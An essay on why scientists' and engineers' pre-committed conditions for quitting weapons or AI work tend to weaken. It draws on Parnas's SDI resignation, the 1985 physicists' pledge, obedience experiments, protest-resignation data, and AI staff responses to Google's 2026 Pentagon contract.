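Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the programme's office invited him in May 1985 to join a panel on the computing problems, for $1,000 a day. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and was a consultant to the US Navy. He resigned on 28 June and submitted with his letter eight short essays, which were later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). In them he insisted that he did not object to weapons research in general, and that his conclusions came from the particular features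 of this project.

Parnas's argument begins with how software differs from most other engineering. If an engineer puts slightly more weight on a beam, it bends slightly more. Because such changes are gradual, engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises after testing only a few cases. A program can have too many separate states to test them all, and a tiny change can make it behave completely differently. He thought mathematical proof was still far from able to handle even small software systems.

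Ordinary software becomes reliable because people use it, find the errors and fix them. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes written on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam. A missile-defence system could not be made reliable this way, because its designers could not stage a realistic nuclear attack in advance, and a real one would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program.

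Other features of the problem made this worse. The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys whose behaviour the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They couldn't know which sensors and weapons would survive the opening of the attack, or how many calculations the computers would have to finish each second. The system would also be the largest software project ever attempted, and different teams would keep changing its parts. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to work, nobody could be confident beforehand that it would.

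The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science ruled out such a program. This is probably right, but Parnas did not need to show that the program was impossible, because a country that means to rely on a shield has to know that it works. Simon Worden, an official in the programme, gave a better reply when he said it sought only a better way to deter war, not a perfect defence. An unreliable shield might still make an attacker hesitate, but it would not fulfil Reagan's promise to the public to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

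Parnas also gave three tests of professional responsibility, which Stanford University's *Obligations* paraphrases. Professionals

1. are responsible for their own actions
2. cannot ignore moral or ethical standards
3. must make sure they are solving a real problem, and not just pleasing their superiors

The third test matters most in this case. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of the system wasn't real had repeatedly told him "but it is good for my laboratory". Such scientists could believe they passed the first two tests because they took responsibility for doing honest research, and still fail the third. But the tests, like William Saunders's principles, appear in accounts given after resigning, so they are weak evidence that a rule written in advance makes people leave.

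He left unusually quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he reached his conclusion after two weeks of writing position papers for the panel. He had little time to become attached to the work or the people doing it, and he was working part-time while holding a professorship. He expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised when he did not. In the 1987 interview he said he no longer wanted contracts from the US military, would never work on nuclear weapons, and might work on other weapons if they were precise enough to spare civilians.

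The panel continued without Parnas. Another member, Chuck Seitz, defended the feasibility of the software in a public debate at MIT, which Bowyer (2002) says Parnas's resignation helped bring about. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Parnas testified to a congressional committee that December. His resignation clearly drew attention to the software problem, and his military record made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist, but it is unclear whether the resignation changed any votes in Congress. In 1987 a professional group gave him its Norbert Wiener Award.

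### The pledge to refuse missile-defence money

The same summer, academics were organising a boycott of SDI grants. Physics Today reported that David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign in May 1985. Physicists at the University of Illinois started another, and the two groups later merged their petitions. According to the petition text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. In 2018, AI researchers made a similar pledge on autonomous weapons.

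The signers worried, with good reason, about lending their universities' names to the programme. One SDI official had said that academic participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today, and MIT's president publicly refused to let the university be used that way. Bridger writes that Caltech's president complained that the Pentagon had made Caltech sound like a major centre of SDI research, when one electrical engineer there had a six-month contract.

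The pledge spread quickly, though most of the figures come from its organisers:

| Date | Signers | Share of leading physicists |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | More than 40 campuses | Majority of physics faculty at 12 of them |
| Within about six months of the start | | At least 54% of faculty in the top 14 physics departments |
| May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 physics research departments |
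| October 1986 | Nearly 7,000 faculty and graduate students | Nearly 60% of faculty in 20 top-ranked physics departments |

The figures come, in order, from The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), Bridger, Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’*. The percentages are high, but they describe physics professors, and Physics Today quotes Worden as saying that very little SDI research was basic. The programme depended much more on weapons laboratories and companies such as Lockheed.

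A random survey of 549 physicists, described in the same article, suggests that many signers were making a political statement. Physicists opposed deploying the system by 62 to 23 percent but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. Signers therefore refused money for the one part of the programme that most physicists supported, which makes sense if they aimed to influence Congress. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the money could have turned it down silently.

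Scientists who refused risked losing funding. A Princeton physicist said in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) that the military was "where the money is these days" and that other funds were getting tight. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he didn't much want to give research money to people who openly rejected the department's aims, which put signers' other military grants at risk too. Many signers took such grants, which left a loophole, since research on computing or radar could help missile defence whichever Pentagon office paid for it.

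Some critics objected to the boycott itself. The Harvard Crimson's *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985) warned that democracy would suffer if every technical elite refused to co-operate with elected leaders. That would be a stronger objection to secretly sabotaging a programme than to openly declining a grant, which the government can offer to somebody else. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' doubts about the programme but was uneasy about putting pressure on colleagues. That worry seems more serious, especially for graduate students whose supervisors had signed.

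John Kogut, one of the organisers, hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to reconsider. Support in Congress weakened, and the United States never built the shield that Reagan had described. But thousands of other scientists and engineers took the contracts. Richard Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, wrote that expert studies had weakened the programme's credibility, and the American Physical Society published a particularly damaging one in 1987. Cost and arms control also gave Congress reasons to hold back. The pledge probably helped by making it hard to claim that academic scientists supported the programme, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the studies.

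### Who could afford to refuse?

Staff at government and industrial laboratories usually couldn't choose where their funding came from, so for some of them, signing the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Instead, they circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. More than 1,600 people had signed by June 1986, many of them working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ under the gun*. The professors and the laboratory staff had similar objections, but only the professors promised to refuse the work. Safety researchers at AI companies are mostly in the position of the laboratory staff.

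Timing explains much of this difference. The Göttingen scientists and most signers of the SDI pledge were refusing work they had not started, so they had no project or team to abandon. Parnas had joined, but he left soon afterwards. The chemist George Kistiakowsky's case better shows what happens when someone has been inside for years. He was a veteran presidential adviser who opposed the Vietnam War, but he helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese incursions because he believed that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had assured him it would be used to de-escalate the war. He resigned when military leaders used it to escalate the war instead.

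Kistiakowsky had required the assurance before joining, and he left when events contradicted it. But Bridger writes that he and a small group of similarly disillusioned advisers left quietly and avoided the kind of public protest that was growing on campuses. The public therefore learned much less from his departure than from Parnas's. Going public helped most when the scientists could contradict a specific official claim, as the Göttingen group did within a week of Adenauer's remark.

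Refusing in large numbers also helped, but mainly as evidence of what scientists believed. The Göttingen group and the SDI signers could show that much of a profession objected, which Wiener and Parnas could not do as individuals. Neither group deprived its government of workers it needed at the time. The Göttingen scientists would have been hard to replace on a German bomb project, but nobody was asking them to join one. The SDI office was asking for scientists' help, but it could find others to take the money.

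## Why do quit conditions weaken once a person is inside?

Most of the scientists who publicly refused weapons work had not yet started it. Someone with a quit condition has to refuse from inside, perhaps years after writing the condition, and people overestimate how readily they will defy authority. Once inside, they may also get used to small changes, save their objections for a more important occasion, accept explanations that outsiders never hear, and take their cues from colleagues. The evidence is quite good for the influence of colleagues but surprisingly poor for people getting used to small changes, even though the case for deciding in advance depends heavily on that effect.

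### What people predict and what they do

The psychologist Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues tested whether Dutch students would help with something plainly wrong. The experimenter wanted volunteers for a study that he knew could be traumatic, and asked each student to write a message advertising it as exciting. The students could write it, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee. To report him, they had to fill in a complaint form and put it in a mailbox in the laboratory, as Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) explain in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*. Of 149 students, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do, only 4 percent thought they would write the message.

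Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar test at the University of Palermo, without the ethics committee. The experimenter said that people in his last study had hallucinated after 24 hours of sensory deprivation, that he had stopped some of them from leaving, and that he now wanted to try 72 hours. He also said that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. Then he left each student alone for two minutes to think. Only 21 of 100 students refused to write the message, and none of the others included a warning in it. Of another 100 who only read a description of the situation, 86 predicted that they would refuse.

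Bocchiaro and Zimbardo advise some caution about this comparison, because people asked what they would do get a hint that something is wrong, while students in the laboratory may have thought they were just doing the experimenter a favour.

Fear may explain part of the gap. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one, and 16 percent said they would leave. The researchers then advertised a research job and had male interviewers ask 25 applicants the same questions. All 25 stayed and answered every question. About a third asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions.

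Of the women who imagined the interview, 27 percent expected to feel anger and 2 percent expected fear. In the real interview, 40 percent reported some fear and 16 percent reported anger. The more afraid they were, the less likely they were to challenge the interviewer, while anger made no detectable difference. A researcher writing a quit condition may likewise imagine resigning in anger, but when the time comes be mostly worried about their visa.

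Knowing about the gap doesn't seem to close it. Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure* describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Mazzocco and colleagues had 414 adults read about Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments. In those experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. On a scale from 1 to 31, readers thought on average that they would stop at about 7 and that the average person would stop at about 12. The researchers told half of the readers that 65 percent of Milgram's participants had continued to the maximum shock, and those readers expected more obedience from other people but not from themselves. Milgram's finding looks fairly solid, since *Replicating Milgram*, in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, lists a 2025 study that found similar levels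 of obedience.

We still can't conclude that four in five AI researchers will ignore their quit conditions. The students had a few minutes to decide, with the man who wanted their help just outside the door, while a researcher can take weeks, talk to a friend and reread what they wrote. But a researcher can also put off the decision until after the next model release, and has more to lose than the students, who had almost nothing at stake.

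The experiments also compared different groups of people, so they don't show anyone breaking their word. None of the people making predictions had promised anything, and a guess given to a stranger is probably weaker than a condition someone has thought about for a week and shown to friends. The experiments do show that sincerely expecting to refuse is poor evidence that a person will actually do so.

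### How often officials resign in protest

Real careers are closer to the decision that AI researchers face, but harder to interpret. For their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied officials who had left senior government posts in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government loudly, clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives the main results:

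| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

American officials who protested usually ended their government careers. British ministers kept their seats in parliament, which gave them a place to speak and a way back into office. Weisband and Franck thought this was why so many more British ministers spoke out. An AI researcher is probably somewhere in between, since other employers will want their skills but may not offer the same work.

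Weisband and Franck studied people who left, so their figures omit the most relevant group, those who objected just as strongly and stayed. Shapiro adds that the figures also don't show why some resigners kept quiet, since some may have left on principle and others may have just been tired of Washington. In 1970, Anthony Lake and three other aides quit Henry Kissinger's staff during the dispute over the invasion of Cambodia and did not publicise their reasons, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). They would count as quiet resigners, but if they had promised in advance only to leave, all four would have kept that promise.

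The American rate can also change. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counts more than a hundred principled resignations from the first Trump administration. So the low figure in the table is better evidence that people avoid protests that could harm them than that they can't bring themselves to leave.

### Small steps

Suppose a company cuts a safeguard, such as the hours outside testers get with a new model, by 10 percent every year. Each cut looks modest compared with the year before, but after seven cuts only 48 percent of the original hours are left (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A researcher who had resolved to leave if the hours fell below 80 percent of the original would see that line crossed at the third cut, as the hours go from 100 to 90, 81 and then 73.

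The sums are correct however people behave, but they matter only if people compare each year with the last. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, give the example of an accountant who audits a large client. The accountant will probably notice and refuse to sign if the client's accounts are clean for three years and break the law in the fourth, but may sign the same fourth-year accounts if the client has stretched the rules a little further each year.

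Gino and Bazerman tested this idea with jars of pennies. In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of jars, each containing about $10, and approved or rejected somebody else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, so high estimates paid better. But they risked a $5 penalty if a random check found that they had approved a bad one.

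Half of the participants saw the estimates stay near $10 for ten rounds and then jump to $14. The others saw them rise by 40 cents a round, so that from the eleventh round on both groups saw identical estimates. Gino and Bazerman reported that across four such studies, people were less likely to object when the exaggeration had grown gradually, partly because they failed to notice it.

This result has not replicated. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists one attempt to replicate the paper, which was unsuccessful. Max Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the studies and wrote in February 2025 that it had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper, according to Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where Francesca Gino's co-authors can account for the data in their joint work. According to the same page, Gino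 was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025) reports that Harvard Business School separately concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four later papers, and that she denies it.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the attempts succeeded. That is reason for some doubt about the experiments on predicted disobedience, though their results were similar in two countries, with 77 percent of students obeying in the Dutch version and 79 percent in the Italian one.

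Other work on gradual change has not been overturned so far. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Welsh and colleagues as evidence that people excuse dishonesty more easily when change is gradual than when it is abrupt. Sixteen rounds of penny jars in one session are also a poor model of a career, because over several years people forget the original standard and new colleagues arrive who never knew it. Nobody seems to have tested the effects of those longer-term changes.

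Even if the original penny-jar result had been correct, it would have given some reason to doubt that quit conditions work. The participants already had a fixed limit, since an estimate more than 10 percent too high was unacceptable in every round. In the gradual version, the estimates passed that limit by about the fourth round. If the slow approach had made people miss it, writing down a fixed standard would not have been enough to protect them. But they had to judge the true amount by eye, and a researcher whose condition refers to a published number would have an easier job.

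Much therefore depends on whether a company's changes can be measured. Carlsmith mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example by narrowing the security rules so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to a model's weights. Carlsmith had not looked into this closely and thought the changes might have been reasonable. A researcher can't easily say what percentage of the original policy such a change removes, so even someone who remembers the first version clearly could struggle to say when the changes had added up to too much.

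### Saving influence for later

In 1968 James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, published an essay in *The Atlantic* about how officials with doubts about the Vietnam War had come to help run it. One of his explanations was the "effectiveness trap". Officials' most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and they may lose it if they object too loudly or too often. So it seems wiser to give way on today's issue and save their influence for a more important one.

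The same reasoning will apply next time, as long as a bigger decision might lie ahead. This is particularly dangerous for AI safety staff, because many of them expect future models to be far more dangerous than current ones, so the most important decision nearly always seems to lie in the future. Carlsmith lists "freaking out at the right time" among the useful things an AI company could do, but is also wary of stories in which Anthropic does such things at a crippling cost to its business. Employees should be equally wary of stories in which they will speak up when it matters most.

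Albert Hirschman, who drew on Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, described a stronger version of the trap. Officials often stay because they believe things would be worse without them. On that view, the more harmful an organisation becomes, the stronger the reason to stay, because there is more harm to prevent. A researcher who had planned to leave if the company abandoned its safety policy may then treat the abandonment as a reason to stay, believing that the company now needs them more than ever.

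Thomson also described how colleagues of George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalating the war, made him their official devil's advocate. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had heard the opposing case, and the escalation continued. Hirschman observed that people can discount a dissenter's position once they can predict it, and that a dissenter who accepts this role as a member of the team gives up the threat to resign. A safety researcher whom everyone expects to object at every launch meeting may be in much the same position.

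Staying can still be the right choice. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. Robert Bork, the solicitor general, also disagreed with the order but carried it out, because he thought it would cripple the Justice Department if everyone left. Shapiro defends Bork, pointing out that he kept the prosecution team going and appointed a new special prosecutor under workable rules.

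Richardson's resignation was closer to a quit condition than to a sudden act of conscience, because he had promised a Senate committee that he would not fire Cox without cause. Shapiro notes that in the week before he resigned, Richardson had helped press Cox to accept compromises that would have greatly limited the investigation. He had conceded a good deal on the substance, but he kept the specific promise. Bork told Congress that he had made no such promise to the Senate.

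Thomson was one participant looking back, and nobody knows how often people who save their influence eventually use it. Writing about officials who resisted from inside the Trump administration and others who resigned, Clark discusses what the legal scholar David Luban calls "desk mitigators" and reports his stern advice about the risk of remaining. Someone who believes they are staying to limit the damage could try to name an occasion when they used some of their influence, and a situation in which they would use the rest. If they can't do either, they are probably in the trap.

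### Explanations that outsiders never hear

When a company does something that looks bad from outside, its staff usually hear why. The explanation may be true and may depend on facts the company has good reason to keep confidential. But outsiders can't check it, and after several such incidents employees and critics can end up with very different views of the company.

Suppose an employee and an outsider both start by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the company has stopped putting safety first. Four independent worrying incidents follow, each twice as likely at a company that has stopped putting safety first as at one that hasn't. The outsider should now put the chance at 64 percent.

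Inside the company, managers explain each incident convincingly. If the employee treats every explanation as settling the matter, their estimate of the chance that the company is unsound will stay at 10 percent. But an unsound company would also have intelligent managers who believed what they were saying. If a sound company would produce a convincing explanation 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 80 percent of the time, hearing all four explanations should lower the employee's estimate only from 64 percent to about 53 percent. The employee's mistake is to ask whether each explanation is convincing without asking how likely they would be to hear a convincing one even if the company were unsound.

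Quit conditions can weaken without anyone lying. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's record, one commenter thought it extremely implausible that leaders were deliberately deceiving staff, partly because so many people there are the kind who had quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter worried more about leaders with honest but biased beliefs, self-serving accounts that don't feel like deception to the person giving them, and important things that nobody at a big organisation gets round to doing.

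Explanations also get less scrutiny inside a company than in public. Carlsmith writes that a comment posted on Anthropic's behalf seemed misleading about the company's former use of secret non-disparagement agreements, though the commenter later clarified. Anyone who had signed such an agreement could read that comment and contradict it. If a manager gives a similar account at a staff meeting, the people best placed to correct it may already have left.

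Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith had heard that the company suffered from groupthink and was too confident that it would put safety ahead of normal commercial incentives. Carlsmith found this hard to assess from outside and planned to form a view after seeing the culture up close. The plan is sensible because an employee will see far more than a critic can, but if the criticism is right, most of the people who could tell Carlsmith so are outside the company.

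This mechanism has the least direct evidence, since these explanations are by definition hard to study. It is also the hardest for an employee to guard against, because ignoring what they learn at work would be foolish.

### Colleagues, identity and role

In one version of the Palermo experiment, two young women secretly working with the experimenter sat with each student. When the experimenter described his plans, the women told him that what he was doing was wrong and refused to write the message. Seventy-six percent of the students then refused too, compared with 21 percent of those who faced him alone. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point out that Milgram had found something similar. In one of his variations, 90 percent of participants rebelled after watching others do so, and in another, 92 percent gave the maximum shock after watching someone else give it.

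Not all of the students who refused did so out of principle. One admitted that they would have written the message if the two women had not objected. Colleagues can evidently influence a person either way, and at a company where everyone works hard to ship the next model, they will usually push people towards shipping it.

Only hearing about a refusal made little difference to the students. In another version of the experiment, the experimenter mentioned that the previous student had declined, and a note on the computer screen repeated this. Refusals rose only to 26 percent, which could easily be chance. If AI researchers are similar, someone who objects in a meeting may influence colleagues more than a famous resignation at another company. Carlsmith worries that gathering so many safety-minded people at Anthropic could produce groupthink, but he also sees a benefit in having colleagues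 who share his concerns. The Palermo results suggest that both could be true, depending on who speaks first.

Loyalty can also weaken a quit condition. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe whistleblowing as a conflict between loyalty to an organisation and fairness to the people it harms. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports a survey of 150 people from many professions, who poorly predicted how important loyalty and concern for others were to whistleblowing and greatly overestimated the importance of features of the organisation. A person who makes the same mistake when writing a quit condition might prepare for a hostile employer but not for the embarrassment of letting down colleagues they like.

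A job can also change what people think they are there to do. The evidence for this is mostly testimony, such as Richard Feynman's admission that he never thought to reconsider his work on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. A researcher who joined an AI company to keep watch on a dangerous project may, two years later, be responsible for finishing a safety evaluation on deadline. This work is useful, but doing it well takes up most of the attention they might otherwise give to whether the project should exist. Their pay also gives them a reason not to question the project.

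But time inside does not always make people more compliant. Fischer and Gollwitzer summarise a 2005 review that found whistleblowing was more common among people who had tenure, liked their jobs and performed well. Each finding came from at most six studies, and reporting wrongdoing is different from resigning over it. Still, a secure and respected employee can object at less risk than a nervous newcomer. As someone's quit condition weakens over the years, they may become more willing to speak up.

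### When a changed mind is learning

The best reply to all this is that people learn things after they join a company. Someone who relaxes a quit condition after three years may have found out that it was badly designed. Carlsmith, who declined to rule out moving towards his colleagues' views, expected to learn "a ton" from the job, and one of its main attractions for him was the chance to see directly how frontier AI development works. A person who refused in advance to be influenced by any of that would give up a good reason for joining.

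So a shift in someone's views towards those of their colleagues isn't by itself a sign of erosion. Even a rough way to tell erosion from a legitimate change of mind would help.

One test is to ask whether the new reason for staying would have persuaded the person before they joined. Suppose a researcher wrote that they would leave if the company dropped certain safety tests, and it has now dropped them, but the researcher thinks this is fine. If the reason is that the tests never detected anything, their earlier self would probably have agreed. If the reason is that other companies test even less, their earlier self already knew that and wrote the condition anyway. The researcher can still use inside information by imagining giving it to the person they were before they had the job, the friends and the shares. Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos would probably have failed this test when they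 found a new reason to finish the bomb.

People are not very good at imagining what they would have thought, though, so it is better to have a record. Before starting work, Carlsmith wrote in the essay of being substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader seemed to be, and of perhaps wanting to push harder for regulation. If those differences have disappeared in a few years, anyone will be able to see that and ask why.

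An employee can also test a reason on someone who doesn't trust the company. Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to explain its views on AI so clearly that a thoughtful person who distrusted the staff could either be persuaded or say where the staff had gone wrong. An employee could hold their reasons for a change of mind to the same standard. Confidentiality will sometimes limit what they can share, but they can usually say what kind of evidence changed their mind, such as test results they can't discuss. That is a much better answer than "you would understand if you worked there".

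An honest estimate also should not drift in a direction that the person can predict. Suppose a new employee sees a 30 percent chance that the company does net harm. Inside information might raise this to 50 percent or lower it to 10 percent. If the employee thinks the two are equally likely, the average is still 30 percent, which matches their current estimate. But if they are fairly sure that two years at the company will leave them at 10 percent, either they already have evidence that should reassure them now, or they expect the job to change their mind for some reason other than evidence.

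This is harder to apply to a whole company. If nearly everyone who joins comes to view it more favourably, they may all have learned the same reassuring fact. People who become more worried are also more likely to leave, so the staff who remain will look reassured even if nobody's judgement has been distorted. A new employee whose experienced colleagues are all comfortable with the company will therefore probably feel more reassured than they should.

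Timing is another clue. A researcher who relaxes a condition when nothing is close to triggering it has little to gain by doing so. If they relax it the week the company is about to trigger it, they may still be right, but they have an obvious motive to think so and very little time to check.

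## What happened when AI companies crossed lines their staff had named?

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified work for any lawful purpose, although the head of its AI laboratory and its chief scientist had both pledged never to support autonomous weapons. Several people resigned from Google over its military work. The same year, Anthropic rewrote the safety policy that one of its employees had named in a quit condition. The employee decided that the condition had not been met, and nobody appears to have resigned publicly from Anthropic over the new policy.

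### The 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. By July 2018, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed, including Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis (Future of Life Institute, 2018). According to Alex Turner's *why i left google deepmind*, Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed.

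The pledge is not quite a quit condition, because it covers signers' own actions, like leogao's rules about projects, and doesn't specify what they should do if their employer starts to support such weapons. It also doesn't define "support".

Neither gap mattered much in 2018, because Google's own policy also restricted military uses of AI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire, as The Next Web recounts. Google then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. A Google executive could therefore sign the pledge that summer without going against company policy.

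In February 2025 Google deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He told Axios that the company's values had not changed and that the benefits of any project would still have to "substantially outweigh" the risks of harm (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that openly available models had put much of the technology in everyone's hands. Google would concentrate on specialised work it did unusually well, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

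These are serious reasons for changing the policy, but they don't make the last remark true. Hassabis evidently regarded weighing benefits against harms as the real principle, and the bans as an application of it. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. In the terms used for quit conditions, Google had replaced a fairly hard line with a soft one. Outsiders could argue about whether a product was a weapon, but they can't check whether Google's managers weighed the benefits properly.

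### Turner's attempt to stop the contract

Turner, a research scientist, had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. After US Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people in January 2026, Turner began campaigning to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. The campaign soon expanded to cover the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models.

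Anthropic refused because it would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The word "lawful" offered less protection than it might seem to. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with military contractors.

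Turner wanted Google to refuse as well, and considered who could make it do so. Google would probably not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, since AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. But a group of senior staff who all threatened to leave would be fragile, because the company could offer some of them enormous bonuses to stay, and once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving would achieve anything. So Turner decided to rely on one person, Dean, who had been Google's thirtieth employee and was a leader of its Gemini models.

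About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed basic red lines. Dean signed a legal brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon after Turner, encouraged by one of the brief's organisers, asked him to. Turner had recruited eight of the eighteen DeepMind employees who signed. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, the Google signatures made officials more worried that the company might later back out of a deal. Speaking up may therefore have had some effect for a few weeks.

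Dean agreed to have lunch on 17 March. Turner brought a 25-page proposal, drafted on days of leave. It would require a human to control each use of force and bar Google's AI from searching bulk data to build files on people who were not already under investigation. A seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist would review military contracts. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose when they did. Turner had also included some less important provisions to give up in negotiation.

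Several senior employees had privately signalled that they would confront Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if Dean did so first. Turner won't describe the conversation at lunch, except to say that Dean did not take up the suggestion to lead the review body.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner on to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but thought a reply would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept insisting that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner circulated a memo explaining why it probably would, citing its government contracts and antitrust troubles, but apparently persuaded none of them.

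Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 that night.

Turner had also looked for help outside the company, with even less success. At a conference in Paris in February, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". He said the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs, would try to poll its members about a public statement, though there might not be time. He also said that whether Google took the same stand as Anthropic seemed to be up to Google. The association never held the poll or made the statement. Five months earlier, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher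 whom Turner approached, had both signed a call for international red lines on AI that included autonomous weapons among its examples.

### How well does Turner's account hold up?

News reports support the public parts of the story. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* confirms that employees had petitioned Dean, that he had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and that staff learned of the contract from the press. The closest thing to an internal announcement was a note in a routine newsletter that supported a "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a deal. Transformer also reports that managers had repeatedly promised not to give in, but its only source for this is an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner.

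Accounts differ on some details. Transformer reports over 100 names on the petition to Dean, which could be an earlier count. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, an article about DeepMind, reports that more than 580 employees signed an open letter to Pichai after the contract, while other reports say they signed before it or on the same day. Nobody else has confirmed Turner's account of the lunch or of the messages to Hassabis and the policy staff. Turner chose not to quote private conversations and asks readers to discount those parts accordingly.

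The most doubtful part is Turner's guess that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner reasons that a threat from someone so valuable should have produced at least one binding restriction. But the Pentagon was demanding the same terms from every company, and Turner concedes that it would have rejected the 25-page proposal. The contract would look the same if Dean had threatened to leave and Pichai had decided to take the risk, so what Dean did in private remains unknown.

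### What Google agreed to

The contract, which The Information first reported, lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the models are not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

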